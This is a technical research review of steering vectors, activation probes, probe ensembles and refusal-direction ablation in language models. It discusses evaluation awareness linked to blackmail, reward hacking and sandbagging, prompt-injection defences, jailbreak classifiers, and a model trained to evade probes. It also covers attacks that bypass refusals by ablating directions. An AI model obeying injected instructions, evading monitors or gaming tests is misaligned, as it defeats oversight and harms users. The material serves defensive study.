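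Vectors for real behaviours had significant effects on a third to a half of the other behaviours tested, with a median significant change of 0.20 to 0.25 points. A researcher who picked one of these vectors as an "unrelated" control would therefore have a substantial chance of changing the behaviour under study. All 67 behaviours concern how an assistant responds, so they are probably more closely related than books on shelves are to blackmail, but the result still makes the GLM-5 finding less surprising.

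The side effects also followed a few common patterns. One of them, roughly a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, explained about 64 percent of the variation. If many contrasts push a model along the same few axes, two vectors with unrelated meanings can easily change the same behaviour.

A control vector can have side effects even when its cosine similarity to the tested vector is small. Similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects, partly because cosine similarity is symmetric and the effects are not. On the smaller Gemma model, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity to the refusal direction also failed to predict effects on refusal. This seems to conflict with the strong correlations that *Analysing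 the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found between overlap with the refusal direction and jailbreak success, although the two studies used different models and measured safety differently. A better method estimated how a vector would change later layers and then applied probes there. Without any steering, it correctly predicted the direction of 68 to 78 percent of the side effects it flagged.

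Random directions also worked well as controls in *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), which uses steering against prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in an email or web page, hoping an AI agent will obey it. CounterSteer computes a difference-in-means direction between episodes in which a model followed such an instruction and episodes in which it did not, then subtracts that direction from text that the agent retrieves.

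Before using a direction, CounterSteer checks that subtracting it makes attacks succeed less often and adding it makes them succeed more often, without making the model stop acting. Adding the direction raised the attack success rate from 13.5 to 55.8 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 62 to 83 percent on GLM-4.5-Air. Gemma-4-31B already followed every injected instruction, so only subtracting the direction could be informative.

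The second half of this test is especially useful because a damaged agent can look like a defended one if it fails to carry out the attacker's instruction only because it is too confused to do anything. Damage is a less likely explanation for an increase in successful attacks, and matched random directions never produced one. Russinovich also rejected two directions that separated attacks cleanly but did not control the model's response. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* makes the same distinction for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.1-8B. Its direction detected evaluation prompts reasonably well, scoring about 0.81 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the study had to test separately whether the direction caused deliberate underperformance.

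However, random vectors are not always harmless. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* used 270 contrast pairs to build a vector for whether a script or a person would grade the answer, and found that steering with it changed how often Qwen3.6-27B took harmful actions. In an informal follow-up, a reader rebuilt the vector from 48 tasks and compared it with a random Gaussian vector of the same length. The table shows two of the measures, with results for negative and positive steering separated by a slash.

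| Vector and strength | Leaking rate | Reward-hacking score |
|---|---|---|
| Grading vector, 0.1 | 72% / 88% | 13 / 23 |
| Gaussian vector, 0.1 | 78% / 62% | 18 / 17 |
| Grading vector, 0.3 | 34% / 92% | 5 / 32 |
| Gaussian vector, 0.3 | 94% / 48% | 17 / 14 |

The grading vector and the random Gaussian vector changed leaking by similar amounts at both strengths, though in opposite directions, so the leaking result alone would not show that grading mattered. Only the grading vector made much difference to reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. A single Gaussian vector can't show how such vectors usually behave, but it does show that one random draw may be an unreliable baseline at high strength.

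### What separates noise from an unrelated meaning

A Gaussian vector is equally likely to point in any direction. In a space with d dimensions, its cosine similarity with any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d, or 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7B, so only a tiny part of the vector lies along whatever direction controls the behaviour.

Vectors built from sentences differ from Gaussian noise because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose that most differences between sentences lie within 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, and that the direction controlling the behaviour lies there too. An unrelated contrast would then have a typical cosine of 0.1 with that direction, about six times that of Gaussian noise. The number 100 is illustrative, but any such concentration would make unrelated contrasts typically overlap more with the controlling direction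 than noise of the same length does.

Accidental overlap is more likely with only one contrast pair, because nothing averages out incidental differences in word frequency, tone or grammatical form. Four of Anthropic's vectors came from single pairs, and the shelf vector apparently did too. Their large and varied effects may partly reflect noisy estimates. If so, a control built from a hundred pairs would be too easy to beat.

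Random SAE features come from real activations, so they resemble a target feature more closely than Gaussian noise does. But a random feature may represent a rare word or a piece of formatting, while the target features represent broad ideas such as fiction. A closer control would be an equally broad feature that is active equally often but has no apparent connection to testing.

Each kind of control therefore helps to rule out a different explanation.

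| Control | What a similar effect would suggest |
|---|---|
| Gaussian vector of the same length | Any displacement of that size may be enough |
| Random SAE feature | Disturbing many learned features may be enough |
| Unrelated contrast built by the same recipe | The intended meaning may not matter |
| The target vector with its sign reversed | The effect may come from damage, not direction |

Gaussian control vectors of equal length may appear to have no effect mainly because the model is insensitive to most directions. A stricter comparison would also match them by KL divergence, as *SteerCheck* did, and report both results.

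### Reporting results across a family

Before seeing any results, an evaluator could write several contrasts for evaluation awareness and several unrelated ones. Both groups should use the same number of pairs, recording position and range of strengths. The contrasts within each group need to differ in wording and subject, because resampling examples from one source usually changes a vector only slightly. The report should give results for every vector at both signs, including vectors that had no effect.

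In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used a family of this kind to study risk-taking. They built steering vectors with nine methods, from sources such as task instructions, the model's own decisions and personality descriptions, and tested them on four models. At the same dose, they measured each model's reported attitude to risk and its behaviour in a risk-taking task. The directions that changed reported attitudes were largely separate from those that changed behaviour. Similarly, a vector might stop a model from mentioning tests without changing whether it recognises them.

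The number of vectors limits the statistical evidence, however many prompts each one faces. If a target vector has a larger effect than all of m control vectors, the lowest possible permutation p-value is

p = 1 / (m + 1)

With seven control vectors, the p-value cannot fall below 0.125, and it takes 19 to reach 0.05. A high p-value may therefore mean only that the researcher drew few controls. Running ten times as many prompts would give a more accurate measurement of each vector's effect, but no more information about the effects of other random vectors.

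Comparing the best target with the best control is also misleading when the groups differ in size. With 14 targets, ten controls and no real difference between them, the largest effect would come from a target 58 percent of the time. Comparing the average effects of the two groups avoids this bias. At least for random vectors, it is best to average the absolute values of the effects, because a random direction and its opposite are equally likely and their signed effects would tend to cancel.

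Evaluators should keep an unrelated control even if it changes awareness. They could plot each vector's effect on awareness against its effect on misaligned actions. If awareness explains the change in behaviour, target and control vectors should fall along roughly the same line. A control that increases blackmail without changing awareness would suggest another cause. In the automated audits, Anthropic found a noisy trend of this kind, with more concerning behaviour where the model mentioned tests less. But mentions are an imperfect measure of recognition, and a third factor could change both the mentions and the behaviour.

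If several target vectors have the same effect, it is less likely to be an accident of wording, especially when unrelated vectors built in the same way do not have it. The target vectors could still share an error. For example, every contrast between a test and real use might also change how formal or cautious the model is, and suppressing any of the resulting vectors could then make the model less careful. Disagreement between target vectors is just as hard to interpret, because evaluation awareness may have several internal representations, only some of which influence behaviour, or some vectors may be poor estimates of the same representation.

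If a test is meant to find hidden dangers, a developer can reasonably report the highest rate of misbehavior across all the steering vectors, including the controls, because a model that commits blackmail after a small unrelated disturbance may be fragile in other ways too. This rate does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in normal use. A low rate also does not prove that the model is safe, since every vector may have failed to suppress the model's recognition of the test.

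Changing the test itself can provide evidence that does not depend on any vector. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing instructions about the model's own thinking from system prompts eliminated evaluation awareness, even in capable models. It also reports that awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario looked. An evaluator could make those changes without steering and see whether misalignment rises about as much as it does with steering. If it did, the effect of steering would be unlikely to come from an accidental property of one vector, though the new prompt might have changed more than the model's awareness of the test.

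## Ensembles of probes

Comparing an ensemble with a single direction is easier for probes than for steering vectors, because a probe only scores an activation and researchers can combine many scores without changing what the model writes. AI developers already combine probes with other detectors to block misuse, and their results help show when a second detector is worth having.

One kind of ensemble adds less than it seems to. If m linear probes read the same activation h, their average score is

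(1/m) Σᵢ wᵢ·h = w̄·h

Averaging the scores of linear probes that use the same activations gives another linear probe, so the ensemble can't beat the best possible single linear probe. Similarly, steering vectors added at fixed strengths can't beat the best possible single vector, because they sum to one vector. An ensemble of probes can do better only if its members use different inputs, such as different layers or the text itself, or if the researcher combines their scores nonlinearly.

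### Pairing a probe with a text classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The defence uses a probe and external classifiers. The probe reads the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4 in the main experiments, at every layer and token, and smooths its score over neighbouring tokens. The external classifiers are separate language models that read the conversation's text. The researchers fine-tuned a small one from Claude Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one from a model about a third the size of Haiku 4.5.

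Each detector produces a logit, and the ensemble takes a weighted average of two of them:

z = a z₁ + (1 − a) z₂

To measure robustness, the researchers used about 7,000 exchanges in which people who had not contributed to the classifiers' training data tried to jailbreak a model. A language model graded each reply against a rubric, and an attack succeeded if the reply was harmful and the detector did not flag it at any point. The researchers set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1 percent of a standard set of ordinary conversations, so no detector could look better simply by flagging more. Comparing steering vectors at equal side effects serves the same purpose.

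The probe alone had an attack success rate of about 1.4 percent. It beat the extra-small classifier and almost matched the small one while adding negligible computation, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Pairing it with the small classifier gave the lowest attack success rate of all, well below that of either one alone. Pairing the two external classifiers helped only modestly, even though that pair needs more computation.

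The researchers chose the weight a for each pair using the same exchanges as in the final comparison, which slightly inflates every ensemble's measured performance. The effect is probably small for the best pair, because equal weights did almost as well.

The probe is also a kind of ensemble, because its score is the sum of one linear score per layer. All the weights are trained together, and the probe did worse when it used fewer layers. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, uses the more conventional method of fitting a separate linear probe at each of six layers.

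### Why the second text classifier added so little

Cunningham and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairs to how often their members make the same mistakes. Across the jailbreak attempts, the small classifier's scores had a lower rank correlation with the probe's scores than with the extra-small classifier's.

For example, suppose a detector's scores for harmful exchanges are normally distributed, with a mean two standard deviations above the threshold. The table applies the variance formula for averaged scores, using illustrative correlations and keeping the mean and threshold fixed.

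| Detectors averaged | Correlation between them | Reduction in variance | Harmful exchanges missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 10% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 0.8 | 19% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 35% | 0.7% |

Averaging sixteen detectors with a correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance by only about 19 percent. Averaging two equally good detectors reduces it more if their correlation is below 0.625, so looking for a different kind of detector is usually more useful than training another of the same kind.

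A low correlation is not always a good sign, because a detector that gave random scores would have zero correlation with any other detector. Random scoring can't explain the low correlation here, since the probe was more accurate than the extra-small classifier and still agreed less with the small classifier than the extra-small one did.

The test may also favour the probe if the people who wrote the jailbreaks were working against external classifiers, as in the paper's earlier trials. They would then have looked for attacks that such classifiers miss, and any other kind of detector would seem to complement the classifiers unusually well.

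A live trial avoids this problem, because the attackers faced the complete system. In that version, the probe monitors all traffic and sends about 5.5 percent of it to the external classifier. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. In about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Attackers had found five in 569,000 attempts against an earlier two-stage system without a probe.

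At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one vulnerability about 48 percent of the time, so the trial can't establish that the ensemble is more robust. The new system also refused slightly more real traffic, 0.050 percent compared with 0.036 percent. Its computational saving is much clearer, since it needed only about an eighth as much computation.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

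A detector also has to work on inputs unlike its training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on inputs that differed in several ways, including prompts of up to about a million tokens.

A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99 percent of attacks placed in very long prompts, because the average diluted the score of a short harmful passage. A linear probe that took the highest running average missed 2 percent, but flagged 14 percent of ordinary long prompts. The researchers preferred a probe that uses attention weights to average scores within ten-token windows, then takes the highest result. It missed 3 percent of the attacks and flagged 1 percent of the ordinary prompts.

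Choosing a better architecture reduced error much more than retraining the same one. The best architecture lowered the overall error score from 0.064 to 0.025. Training each architecture from 100 random starting points and keeping the best on validation data typically lowered the score by only 0.003.

Kramár and colleagues selected one probe from these 100 versions and did not average them. Averaging would probably have helped the linear probe little, since even the version that happened to do best on the test data scored 0.061. One attention probe varied far more, from 0.076 for a typical version to 0.022 for the best, so averaging might have had more effect.

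They did test another way to combine detectors, a cascade in which the probe classifies cases where its score is very low or very high and a language model classifies the rest. Sending 8 percent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide. The two detectors had different weaknesses, which would help explain the gain. The preferred probe missed 2 percent of known jailbreaks and 42 percent of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9 and 21 percent.

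The paper also shows that a cascade can reach the lowest error without random choices. Switching at random between two cascades gives an average error between theirs, which can't be lower than the better cascade's error. Random switching is useful only for reaching an amount of compute between theirs. The same argument applies to drawing one steering vector at random per run, so the average score over runs can't exceed that of the best vector in the set.

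Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, seem to disagree about architecture. They trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, then tested them on data increasingly different from the training data. Most architectures were about equally robust, although linear probes could be much less so. The choice of layer and the way a probe pooled information across tokens mattered more than architecture.

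The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Many of the Gemini architectures differ mainly in how they pool token scores, so both papers suggest that the choice of pooling method is important. The best method depends on the task, since averaging over the answer worked well for judging correctness but failed for finding a short attack in a long prompt.

Some of these choices make little difference until a probe is tested on data unlike its training data. With Llama-3.1-8B and short answers, a middle-layer probe scored 0.63 on familiar data and a top-layer probe scored 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the probes were trained on several datasets for a different task, the scores fell to 0.35 and −0.14.

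One baseline, the probability the model assigned to its own answer, needs no training and scored 0.57 throughout. Several existing methods combine a probe with this baseline, but most did worse than the baseline alone once the data changed. Stacey and colleagues gave the baseline more weight, and the probe less, for examples further from the training data. Their combination scored 0.66 on familiar data and never fell below 0.57. It failed on long answers, where the baseline was no better than chance.

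An ensemble therefore needs members that still work on the new data and members that make different mistakes. Stacey and colleagues also cite work by Sky CH-Wang and colleagues in which an ensemble of probes with linear outputs did not always generalise well.

Even modest changes can hurt a probe. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), ordinary probes trained on one set of mathematics problems scored 63.0 on another, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Probes using activations expressed relative to a set of reference examples scored 75.3, but this method brought no average gain for detecting unsafe content. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that typing errors can make probes fail even when the model still interprets the request mostly correctly. The errors mostly disturb activations at the misspelt word, so several probes reading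 that position would probably fail together.

Some probes are less fragile. *Legible Failures* (2026) used a probe to detect when a model had mixed up which details in a prompt belonged together. Without retraining, the probe still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did. This held on all six models under each of three changes to the data, and on five of the six when two changes occurred at once.

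Deliberate evasion is a harder test. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) trained a model to evade a linear probe that averages over tokens. Other probes that average over tokens, including newly trained ones, then also missed much of the behaviour, but attention probes and probes that use the highest token score still caught it.

### Why a good probe can be a poor steering vector

These results may not carry over to steering. The same direction can serve as a probe or a steering vector, but the direction that best detects a concept is often a poor one for controlling it.

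Suppose that a behaviour depends only on the first coordinate of an activation, h₁, which also contains noise, and that the second coordinate, h₂, contains only the same noise. The best probe reads h₁ − h₂, because the subtraction cancels the noise. But a steering vector of length 1 in this direction moves h₁ by only 0.71, and it moves h₂ equally far, which does not affect the behaviour. The difference in means points entirely along h₁, so it steers the concept better even though it reads it less accurately.

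Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They built a series of directions running from a noise-cancelling probe to the difference in means:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in means, and Σ_W describes how activations vary within a class. A small λ gives noise cancellation more weight, while a very large λ leaves only the difference in means. The researchers compared the directions at equal KL divergence on neutral sentences.

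The best probes separated examples with and without the concept almost perfectly, scoring 0.96 to 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The difference in means scored 0.60 to 0.89. For steering, the best direction lay closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

How well probes steer compared with the difference in means depends on the concept. The best probe steered 21 to 64 percent as strongly as the difference in means for truthfulness, but about as strongly for sentiment. This may help explain why Zhao and colleagues, who steered film reviews towards joy, did not find that probes steered worse.

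Averaging more probes is unlikely to close the gap between detection and steering if they all rely on the same noise-cancelling component. This component improves detection but adds the same error to every steering vector, so averaging does not remove it.

Restricting which directions a probe can use seems more promising. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) limits probes to directions with a large effect on later computation. This substantially improved steering, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent.

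In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a linear probe almost perfectly distinguished headings that introduce code from headings that introduce reasoning, but its direction was far worse than the difference-in-means vector at stopping the model from using tools. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) suggests one reason for such failures: a concept can be present in the activations without aligning with the directions that determine the next token.

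### Vectors that steer the wrong way

A vector can also detect a concept well but consistently steer the model away from it. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such vectors by computing a difference-in-means vector for the output of each attention head, the part of a layer that gathers information from other tokens. In one Qwen head, the vector for wealth-seeking scored 0.97 at detecting the concept, where 0.5 is chance. Yet adding it made the model choose wealth-seeking answers less often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

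An inverted vector has the wrong effect on average, not just on some anti-steerable prompts, so reversing its sign can fix it. Torop and colleagues found examples in all 15 combinations of three models and five concepts. But they searched for clear cases, so the examples do not show how common inverted vectors are.

Inverted vectors are a particular problem for inference-time intervention (ITI), an established method that steers many heads at once. ITI picks the heads whose vectors best detect the concept and pushes each one in the direction its vector indicates. If all the heads have equally strong effects and a quarter of the vectors are inverted, half of the total effect cancels out. Doubling the steering strength would restore the full effect, but it would also move every head twice as far.

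Torop and colleagues instead reversed the vectors that seemed to be inverted. This improved ITI in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9 to 138 percent, and the three exceptions were all on Qwen. They tuned the strength and the number of heads separately for the original and corrected methods, with a limit on degraded text, so the gains are unlikely to come from stronger steering alone.

The same inverted vectors would work well in a probe ensemble because they detect the concept accurately. Choosing vectors by detection accuracy, as ITI does, can therefore produce a steering ensemble whose members have opposing effects.

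### Combining scores and combining vectors

Combining steering vectors is riskier than combining probe scores, even when every vector has the right sign. A bad probe changes only the ensemble's final score, and the researcher can lower its weight later using stored results. Cunningham and colleagues could try many weights on the same 7,000 exchanges. With steering, every new set of weights changes the model's activations, so the researcher has to generate and score new text.

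Steering vectors can also interact. If f is an outcome and H is its curvature, as in the earlier analysis of sampling, adding v₁ and v₂ together has an effect of about

∇f·(v₁ + v₂) + ½(v₁ᵀHv₁ + v₂ᵀHv₂) + v₁ᵀHv₂

The last term appears only when both vectors are present, so testing each vector alone can't reveal it. Two vectors that are harmless separately could damage the text together. Averaged probe scores have no such term, because neither probe changes the other's input.

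The argument about correlated errors still applies to steering in a limited form, but the most successful pair in *Constitutional Classifiers++* combined two very different detectors, one using activations and the other using text. The closest steering equivalent would be to combine a vector with a written prompt, rather than to average several difference-in-means vectors.

Before combining vectors, a researcher should test how each one alone affects behaviour, with both signs. Torop and colleagues propose a first check that takes less compute and requires no generated text. They steer one head and measure whether later heads that detect the vector's concept respond as if it were more or less present. The check correctly classified 82 percent of 90 vectors chosen for their clear normal or inverted effects. It may be less accurate for vectors with weaker effects.

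## Random ablation and dropout during training

Randomness has a better chance of helping during training than when a researcher steers a finished model, whose weights cannot adjust to it. If training removes a random part of the network at each step, later steps change the weights so that the network works without that part, and the researcher can turn the randomness off before anyone uses the model. Some of the gains may still come from a change in dose.

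### What dropout does to the weights

Dropout, the standard example of random ablation during training, switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, often half of them. All the units are on when the trained network is used. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, suggested that ordinary training lets units correct one another's mistakes in ways that work only on the training data. Dropout often removes the other units that a unit relies on, so each unit has to be useful in many different combinations. On a set of handwritten digits, adding dropout to a network that already had a limit on the size of its weights cut the test error from 1.35 to 1.05 percent.

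For linear regression, the effect has an exact formula. Let xᵢⱼ be the value of feature j in example i, yᵢ the correct answer, and wⱼ the weight on feature j. For each example, dropout keeps each feature with probability p and divides the kept ones by p. If rᵢⱼ is 1 for a kept feature and 0 for a dropped one, the prediction is

ŷᵢ = Σⱼ (rᵢⱼ/p) xᵢⱼwⱼ

The factor rᵢⱼ/p has a mean of 1 and a variance of (1 − p)/p. The average prediction is therefore the same as without dropout, and its variance is ((1 − p)/p) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ²wⱼ². The expected squared error of a random prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance, so adding up all the examples gives

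E‖y − ŷ‖² = ‖y − Xw‖² + ((1 − p)/p) Σⱼ wⱼ²‖xⱼ‖²

where X is the table of all the xᵢⱼ and xⱼ is its column for feature j. The second term is a penalty on large weights. Its multiplier (1 − p)/p is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 1 when p is 0.5.

If the features are perpendicular, the best response to this penalty is to multiply every weight by p. If the data instead contain m identical copies of a useful feature, spreading a total weight s equally over the copies reduces the penalty from s² to s²/m, so the model can keep more of the total weight. With p = 0.5, the total weight falls to 50 percent of its original value if there is one copy, but only to 91 percent if there are ten. Dropout during training therefore favors spreading weight over redundant features. Randomly gating a steering vector at inference adds the same kind of variance, but the model can't respond by spreading its weights.

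The randomness also has little value after training. Srivastava and colleagues compared the full network, using rescaled weights, to the average prediction of several randomly thinned networks. It took about 50 thinned networks to match the full one, and adding more improved the result by well within one standard deviation.

Even in training, a fixed penalty can sometimes replace the random draws. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derived a penalty that approximates dropout in logistic regression and found that training with it gave similar results. Only examples containing a feature contribute to the penalty on its weight, and they contribute little when the model's prediction is confident. This favours rare but informative features. In a simulation with 50 such features among 1,000 useless ones, dropout was 73 percent accurate on examples containing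 a useful feature, compared with 66 percent for an ordinary penalty on squared weights.

Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis derived similar penalties for transformers in *Explicit Dropout* (2026). Their seven-layer image classifier was 85.1 percent accurate when trained with random dropout in its feed-forward networks, which process one position at a time, and 86.1 percent accurate when a penalty replaced the random dropout. Random masks were therefore not necessary for the benefit of dropout. The one-point gain is larger than the variation between runs, which was about half a point, but the penalties have adjustable strengths that may have allowed more tuning. Adding a second penalty to the attention computation gave accuracies from 83.9 to 86.4 percent, depending on which part they penalised.

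### A weaker signal with less shared noise

Dilution and a real benefit can occur together. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) analyses a small "student" network that learns from examples labelled by a fixed "teacher" network, with random errors added to the labels. Each of the student's hidden units is active with probability r at each training step. The student's weights have a signal component, which points along the teacher's weights, and a noise component perpendicular to it.

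In the main example, the student had two hidden units and the teacher had one. With dropout at r = 0.68, each student unit was less closely aligned with the teacher than without dropout. But the noise in the two units was also less correlated, and the student's error on new examples was substantially lower. The network adds its units' outputs, so independent noise partly cancels, as it does when a researcher averages steering vectors with independent errors.

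This follows from the equations for the start of training. A unit learns only when it is active, so its signal and the squared length of its noise both grow in proportion to r. Two units pick up the same noise only when both are active for the same example, so their shared noise grows in proportion to r². Lowering r from 1 to 0.5 therefore halves the signal but cuts the shared noise to a quarter.

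This comparison holds the learning rate fixed, and a high learning rate makes a network fit more of the noise. Raising the learning rate enough to restore the original output signal also restores the shared noise to its original level, and makes each unit's own noise larger than it was without dropout. Mori and Mignacco accordingly found that no dropout is best at the start of training if the learning rate is also tuned. With the learning rate fixed at 1, their formula gives a best r of 0.91 when the labels contain no errors and 0.34 when the errors have a variance of 1. Some of dropout's apparent benefit therefore comes from compensating for a learning rate that is too high for noisy data, much as gating can appear to help when a steering vector is too strong.

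Later, in the middle stage of training, the best r for small learning rates was above 11/12, and dropout gave a modest improvement. Heavy dropout could also stop the student's units from specialising, leaving each equally aligned with all of the teacher's units. Heavy dropout was still worthwhile when the labels were very noisy, but little or no dropout was best when they were nearly correct. The theory assumes that the student never sees an example twice, so it does not cover memorisation of repeated data, one of the main problems that dropout is meant to reduce.

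### Ablating a refusal direction at random

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which uses random ablation to make a model's refusals harder to bypass. Several directions can influence refusal in an ordinary model, but ablating just one often stops the model from refusing, and jailbreaks tend to weaken that same direction. DeepRefusal randomly ablates this direction during fine-tuning and trains the model to refuse anyway.

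The researchers compute difference-in-means directions at many layers and token positions, then choose one that makes the model refuse harmless requests when added and comply with harmful ones when ablated. During fine-tuning, they open a gate for each layer with probability p and another for each token within that layer with the same probability, and ablate the direction only where both gates are open. With p = 0.5, this directly affects a quarter of the layer-token sites. The direction may be missing at more sites, because removing it from the residual stream also removes it from the input to later layers until one of them writes it back.

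The training data contain 2,000 harmful requests and about 4,500 harmless ones. Some harmful examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply, which the model has to abandon to refuse. This prepares the model for prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of the reply. Fine-tuning takes about 45 minutes on one graphics card.

Xie and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and reported that attack success fell by about 95 percent. The results for Llama 3 at different values of p are the most useful, because every version used the same data. CodeAttack hides a harmful request in a programming task, and GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of text that makes the model comply. In the "new direction" attack, the researchers compute a refusal direction from the fine-tuned model and ablate it. The last column gives the share of harmless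 but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused.

| p | Sites ablated in training | CodeAttack success | GCG success | New direction success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.7% | 50% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 14.0% | 34% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.8% | 22% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.0% | 2% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0% | 2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
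| 1 | 100% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Ablation clearly made the model more robust, since the version trained without it (p = 0) had the same harmful prefixes and refusal training. The evidence that randomness helps is weaker. Ablating the direction everywhere gave about the same protection as p = 0.5, but the model refused nearly half of the harmless prompts. The random gates may therefore help mainly by reducing the total amount of ablation. Removing a fixed fraction of the direction at every site, or all of it at every fourth site, would test this, but neither is among the reported variants.

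The high refusal rate at p = 1 may arise specifically because DeepRefusal also ablates the direction on harmless prompts. At p = 1, the model never trains on those prompts with the direction in place, but the direction is present in normal use. The old and new refusal mechanisms may then both make the model more likely to refuse. At lower values of p, the model sometimes trains in conditions closer to those in normal use. If this explanation is right, training on harmless prompts without ablation could solve the problem as well as randomness does.

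Robustness varied between models. On Llama 2, fine-tuning reduced the success rate of ablating a new direction from 90.4 to 36.9 percent. On Mistral, fine-tuning reduced CodeAttack's success rate from 86.5 to 73.5 percent, while CircuitBreaker, a defence that disrupts harmful activations, reduced it to 15.4 percent.

Utility fell mainly in conversation. On Llama 3, the general knowledge score hardly changed, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.4 to 72.4 percent, and the score on MT-Bench, a 10-point conversation benchmark, fell from 6.89 to 5.94. MT-Bench scores fell by 0.38 to 0.95 points across the four models. The same fine-tuning without ablation lowered them by 0.46 to 1.15 points, so most of the loss seems to come from the fine-tuning. Llama 3 was the only model that scored lower with ablation than without it.

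Only the location of the ablation was random. Xie and colleagues tried recomputing the refusal direction during fine-tuning, but the recomputed directions were unstable and often didn't control refusal, so they kept one fixed direction. When they trained with recomputed directions, ablating a new direction in the finished Llama 3 model succeeded 75.8 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent in the main experiment. Using a different direction at each layer did about as badly, at 77.4 percent. Both variants may have failed because ablating a direction that doesn't control refusal puts little pressure on the model to learn another way to refuse. Neither variant sampled from a set of directions that each control refusal, so random directions could still be useful if researchers checked them first.

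### Ablating every direction found so far

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, by Coalson and Hong (2026), ablates refusal directions in sequence instead of at random. In the first round, the researchers find a refusal direction and fine-tune the model to refuse without it. They then search the fine-tuned model for another direction, ablate both, and train again. In round k, they ablate the subspace spanned by all k directions, at every layer and token, while training on harmful prompts. The aim is for the model to keep refusing when an attack suppresses some of its refusal mechanisms. "Fail-closed" is an engineering term for a system that defaults to the safe outcome when part of it breaks.

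On harmless prompts, the researchers leave all the directions in place and train the model to keep its next-token probabilities close to the original model's. They run ten rounds and keep the version that does best on 50 separate harmful prompts. In a test on Gemma 2 2B, the average success rate of four strong attacks fell from 54.8 to 1.2 percent over the first seven rounds.

Coalson and Hong compared their method with DeepRefusal on five models and six attacks. Each table entry gives average attack success, compliance with 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the MT-Bench score.

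| Model | No added defence | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% / 72% / 6.0 | 1.9% / 60% / 5.2 | 1.0% / 46% / 5.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% / 98% / 6.4 | 1.8% / 70% / 5.5 | 0.5% / 92% / 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% / 98% / 6.8 | 2.5% / 34% / 6.3 | 1.1% / 88% / 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% / 100% / 6.8 | 7.4% / 62% / 5.9 | 4.6% / 76% / 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% / 94% / 7.0 | 2.7% / 72% / 6.0 | 1.1% / 96% / 7.1 |

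Across all the models, fail-closed training reduced average attack success to 1.6 percent, compared with 3.3 percent for DeepRefusal. The 95 percent interval for the difference was 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points. Its advantage in compliance with harmless prompts was larger on every model except Llama 2, where it refused more of them than DeepRefusal did. On Gemma 2 9B, an attack that rearranges the words of the request succeeded 21.5 percent of the time after fail-closed training but never against DeepRefusal. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs activations in whatever way best provokes a harmful reply, reduced average attack success to 2.1 percent. The difference from fail-closed training was not statistically significant.

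Comparing fail-closed training with DeepRefusal does not isolate the effect of systematic versus random ablation, because the two methods also differ in how they find directions, how many they remove, what they do on harmless prompts and where their training replies come from. Fail-closed training uses replies written by the model itself, which Coalson and Hong found lowered attack success compared with fixed replies. DeepRefusal trains a small set of added weights, whereas fail-closed training updated all the weights of four of the models. That difference probably matters little, because fail-closed training worked about equally well with either approach on the two models tested both ways.

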